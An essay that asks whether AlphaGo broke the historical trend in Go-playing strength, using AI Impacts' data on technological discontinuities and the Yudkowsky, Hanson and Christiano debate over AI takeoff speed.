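The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight. According to Grace, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, and the atomic bombs of 1945 then had about 4,500 times its power. In 1987, a new ceramic superconductor (a material that loses all electrical resistance when cold enough) put the record temperature for superconduction 140 years ahead of its trend. AlexNet was a much smaller jump, less than ten years ahead of its trend.

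AlphaGo Fan was four to seven years ahead of the recent trend and about 12 years ahead of the slower one, so its jump was much closer in size to AlexNet's. Its lead would equal a century of progress only if earlier programs had gained 12 Elo points a year, a seventh of the slowest estimate.

The superconductor does resemble AlphaGo in that progress sped up. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace noticed sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace made this count quickly and thought it needed checking.

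Land speed records are a closer parallel, and they show no discontinuity when measured against a single linear trend. They had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, and soon after the first jet-propelled car they were rising by 164 mph a year, but the new records came too close together for any one of them to be far ahead. The versions of AlphaGo also followed one another quickly, so comparing each one with the one before hides much of the change too.

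Thresholds can have the opposite effect and make steady progress look abrupt. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, which ships had set until then. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossings until they could fly some 1,600 miles non-stop. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first plane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of that trend. Beating a professional at Go without a handicap is a similar threshold. Programs were improving and needed fewer handicap stones each year, but they still had no wins against professionals without a handicap. Elo ratings include that earlier progress, which is partly why AlphaGo's jump looks smaller in Elo than in most retellings.

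### The closest comparison class

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measure. A "feature" is something desirable that is not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" comes close to that purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day. The group also separated usable products from technical measures such as light intensity.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Large ones |
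|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Playing strength in Go best fits the category of product performance proxies, because Go programs are built to win and Elo measures how often they do. This placement is an inference, since AI Impacts never classified Go. One could object that many Go programs were research projects, not products.

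If AlphaGo belongs with these six trends, a jump of its size is unremarkable. Two of the six had a discontinuity, both smaller than a century of progress. Six trends drawn at random from the 38 would include no large discontinuity only about 4% of the time, so this class is probably smoother than the rest (the percentage is calculated from AI Impacts' counts, not published by it). But Grace found the pattern by looking through the finished data, where some pattern was likely to turn up. The count of zero large discontinuities also depends on a judgement about missing records. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, which AI Impacts attributed to earlier machines it probably didn't know about.

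Grace left open whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into improving them. This question matters more for Go, since much of the argument over AlphaGo depends on the answer.

### What Yudkowsky concluded from Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky called this "foom" and thought it plausible, while Hanson expected many firms to make gradual progress together.

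When DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky described it as at least a decade ahead of the trend. DeepMind's paper had instead said that people had thought the feat was at least a decade away. Yudkowsky was more alarmed by what the result suggested about intelligence in general. People play Go largely by intuition, and if fairly simple neural networks could acquire that intuition, human intelligence might be less complicated than it seemed.

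A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a 2016 discussion, objected that this argument proves too much. When programs beat professionals at draughts or chess, people could have said that search through many possible moves was the foundation of intelligence, and that only engineering remained. They could have said it again when tree search took Go programs to dan level, since amateurs and professionals presumably use the same kind of brain. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about general intelligence from a single game, but it does not weaken the claim about the speed of progress.

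AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and used one network where earlier versions had two, gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that it counted against Hanson in several respects. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's basic design, yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger. Hanson had also expected AI developers to depend on components from many other firms, which would stop any one laboratory from getting far ahead. And Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in two years, without an AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", and that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress as a result.

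The point about human knowledge is the best supported of these. AlphaGo Zero was rated above every earlier version, so the lack of human games evidently did it little harm. But this is evidence about what a Go program needs to learn from, and it would be just as strong if progress had been perfectly smooth. The claim about speed is weaker, because programs were further along than "nowhere near" suggests. They had already beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap in 2013.

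### Hanson's reply: a Go program is a narrow product

Hanson accepted that progress in a single product can be lumpy. A small team working in secret sometimes finds one idea that makes a large difference. A nation's output grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many teams, and their uneven gains average out. Hanson thought human-level AI would need a range of skills closer to a nation's than to a product's. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary product, so a sudden gain in Go does not depart much from how software usually develops.

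After AlphaGo Zero came out, Hanson added that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and Hanson doubted that finding another tool was much evidence about whether that complexity would become unnecessary.

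The reply is consistent with Hanson's other views, but it makes counterevidence hard to find. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's view of intelligence. AlphaGo's neural networks look like such an example, since without them AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone. Hanson says he discounts it because it is narrow, but a system broad enough to avoid that objection might arrive only after the dispute was over. Hanson did propose a test that could be done sooner, which is to assemble a dataset of software projects and check whether some kinds of AI combine unusual breadth with unusually lumpy progress.

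Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, and AlphaGo is not a general intelligence. A defender of gradual progress could therefore say that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner must gather slowly. Yudkowsky answered that people should write this down as an assumption on which the world's safety depends and watch for evidence against it.

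### Christiano's reply: few people had tried

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how AI Impacts co-founder Paul Christiano later took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. But Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, roughly one in which output doubles within a single year without first doubling over four years.

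Christiano's main point was that very little money or effort had gone into computer Go. A field with few workers still has easy improvements to make, so a well-funded newcomer can make many at once. As a technology becomes valuable, more people compete to improve it, and each new idea makes a smaller difference. On this view, AlphaGo's jump came from a sudden rise in effort in a neglected field. Christiano expected AI that could transform the economy to improve more predictably, because it would be among the least neglected things in the world.

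In the 2021 debate, Christiano estimated how far ahead of schedule AlphaGo had been. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012. That was about on schedule at the earlier pace of one stone a year, and one of the stones came from extra computing power. AlphaGo Zero, however, was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Allowing for hardware and self-play bias, Christiano first estimated seven to nine years, then gave ten as his overall best guess.

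The leading gradualist put the AlphaGo programs, taken together, at AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. The two sides disagree more about how often to expect such jumps in fields that people care about than about the size of this one.

One of Yudkowsky's answers was that Christiano's premise, that a slightly worse version usually comes first, doesn't guarantee smooth results. He argued that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques and yet broke the trend in playing strength, so results might jump even when techniques improve gradually. This is a fair point, and tests of AlphaGo with one or both of its networks removed partly support it, because a few components accounted for much of its strength. But the tests don't establish that the innovation was small, since combining those components took a much larger team and far more computing power than earlier programs had.

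Yudkowsky also suspected that stones were chosen in hindsight as the measure of progress, to make the outcome look predictable. Christiano replied that a stone was only shorthand for a fixed number of Elo points and that the graph of past progress predated AlphaGo.

A third answer was Yudkowsky's prediction that the time between a program first becoming competent at a task and surpassing the best humans would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. AI Impacts' figures do not support that example, since programs took at least as long to cross the human range in Go as in chess. Yudkowsky may have had a later starting point in mind, but Christiano noted that even going from strong amateur to champion took programs decades in both games.

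### Was the result as sudden as people remember?

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that anyone can explain a surprise afterwards. He recalled that a year before AlphaGo, people in the field had not announced that they were about to beat professionals.

Some forecasts, such as Yamashita's of 2011, came close. In early 2015 the games researcher Michael Bowling told the policy researcher Miles Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was further off, writing in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. But the professional who played Zen and Crazy Stone in 2013 gave them a handicap of only four stones, which programs would make up in about four years at that rate. The world champion was probably stronger than that professional, but probably not by another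 six stones. Bostrom therefore seems to have overestimated how far programs had to go more than he underestimated how fast they were improving.

A similar argument took place in 2025, in an online discussion of the dangers of advanced AI. One participant suggested that Go programs had gone instantly from useless training partners to far better ones than any human. Another replied that Zen was already a 5-dan amateur in 2011, stronger than the great majority of hobbyists, and that people did train against it. This participant thought that by 2014 programs were useful even to players preparing to become professionals. Even AlphaGo was not immediately beyond the reach of the best humans, since Lee Sedol won a game against it in March 2016.

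The discussion turned to Scott Alexander's popular retelling, which begins with Handtalk's handicap win over an 11-year-old in 1997 and ends with the match against Lee Sedol. Alexander describes this as going from "dumber than children" to better than any human in 18 years. The participant who had defended Zen called the account accurate, but said it made progress look more discontinuous than it was by leaving out the strong amateur programs of 2011 to 2015.

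The objection is right, and "dumber than children" is also misleading. It makes Handtalk sound too weak, because the children it played were exceptionally strong. These corrections remove the impression that programs went suddenly from incompetence to mastery, but they don't reduce the gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo, which falls outside the missing years.

### From one game to AI in general

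If AlphaGo was a discontinuity after all, how much more likely that makes jumps elsewhere in AI depends on how common jumps are in general. AI Impacts' collection can't show how common they are, because it consists of trends that people already suspected of containing jumps.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities seemed big, and Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests as large and robust. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

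The guess of one third has some support from AI Impacts' earlier work, which had studied eight of the technologies on the list and found large, robust discontinuities in three. Sempere had marked nearly all eight as plausibly big jumps. But the ratings are one person's quick judgements, and the list mixes broad fields such as robotics, which have more places for a jump to occur, with narrow items such as condoms.

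AI is a very broad field, so a jump somewhere in it would not be surprising. If twenty separate AI tasks each had an 8% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 81%. People would remember that jump, as they remember Go, and talk less about tasks like translation or image recognition, where Christiano saw a long slog.

Adding Go to AI Impacts' collection would barely change its totals. So far, 20 of the 38 trends (53%) contain a discontinuity of at least ten years. With Go, the share would be 54% if AlphaGo counts as one and 51% if it does not. This agrees with the group's view that a single case should raise the expected number of jumps only modestly. Among AI trends alone, counting AlphaGo would change the total from none in two to one in three. That change looks larger, but Grace says "two isn't very many" of the AI trends already in the collection.

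The causes of jumps matter as well as their base rate, and a single case can reveal them. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world. AlphaGo is most informative about tasks with those properties. Research that depends on slow experiments lacks them, as does work whose quality is hard to judge.

Christiano's explanation that jumps happen in neglected fields would also limit how far the AlphaGo case generalises. One critic pointed out that this explanation depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. If a small team made a breakthrough in AI with an unfamiliar method, a gradualist could say afterwards that the method had been neglected even though AI as a whole had not. Christiano answered that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones, and that in important fields people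 notice and invest in them well before they take the lead. In Go there was little warning, since programmers had been trying deep neural networks for only about a year when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.
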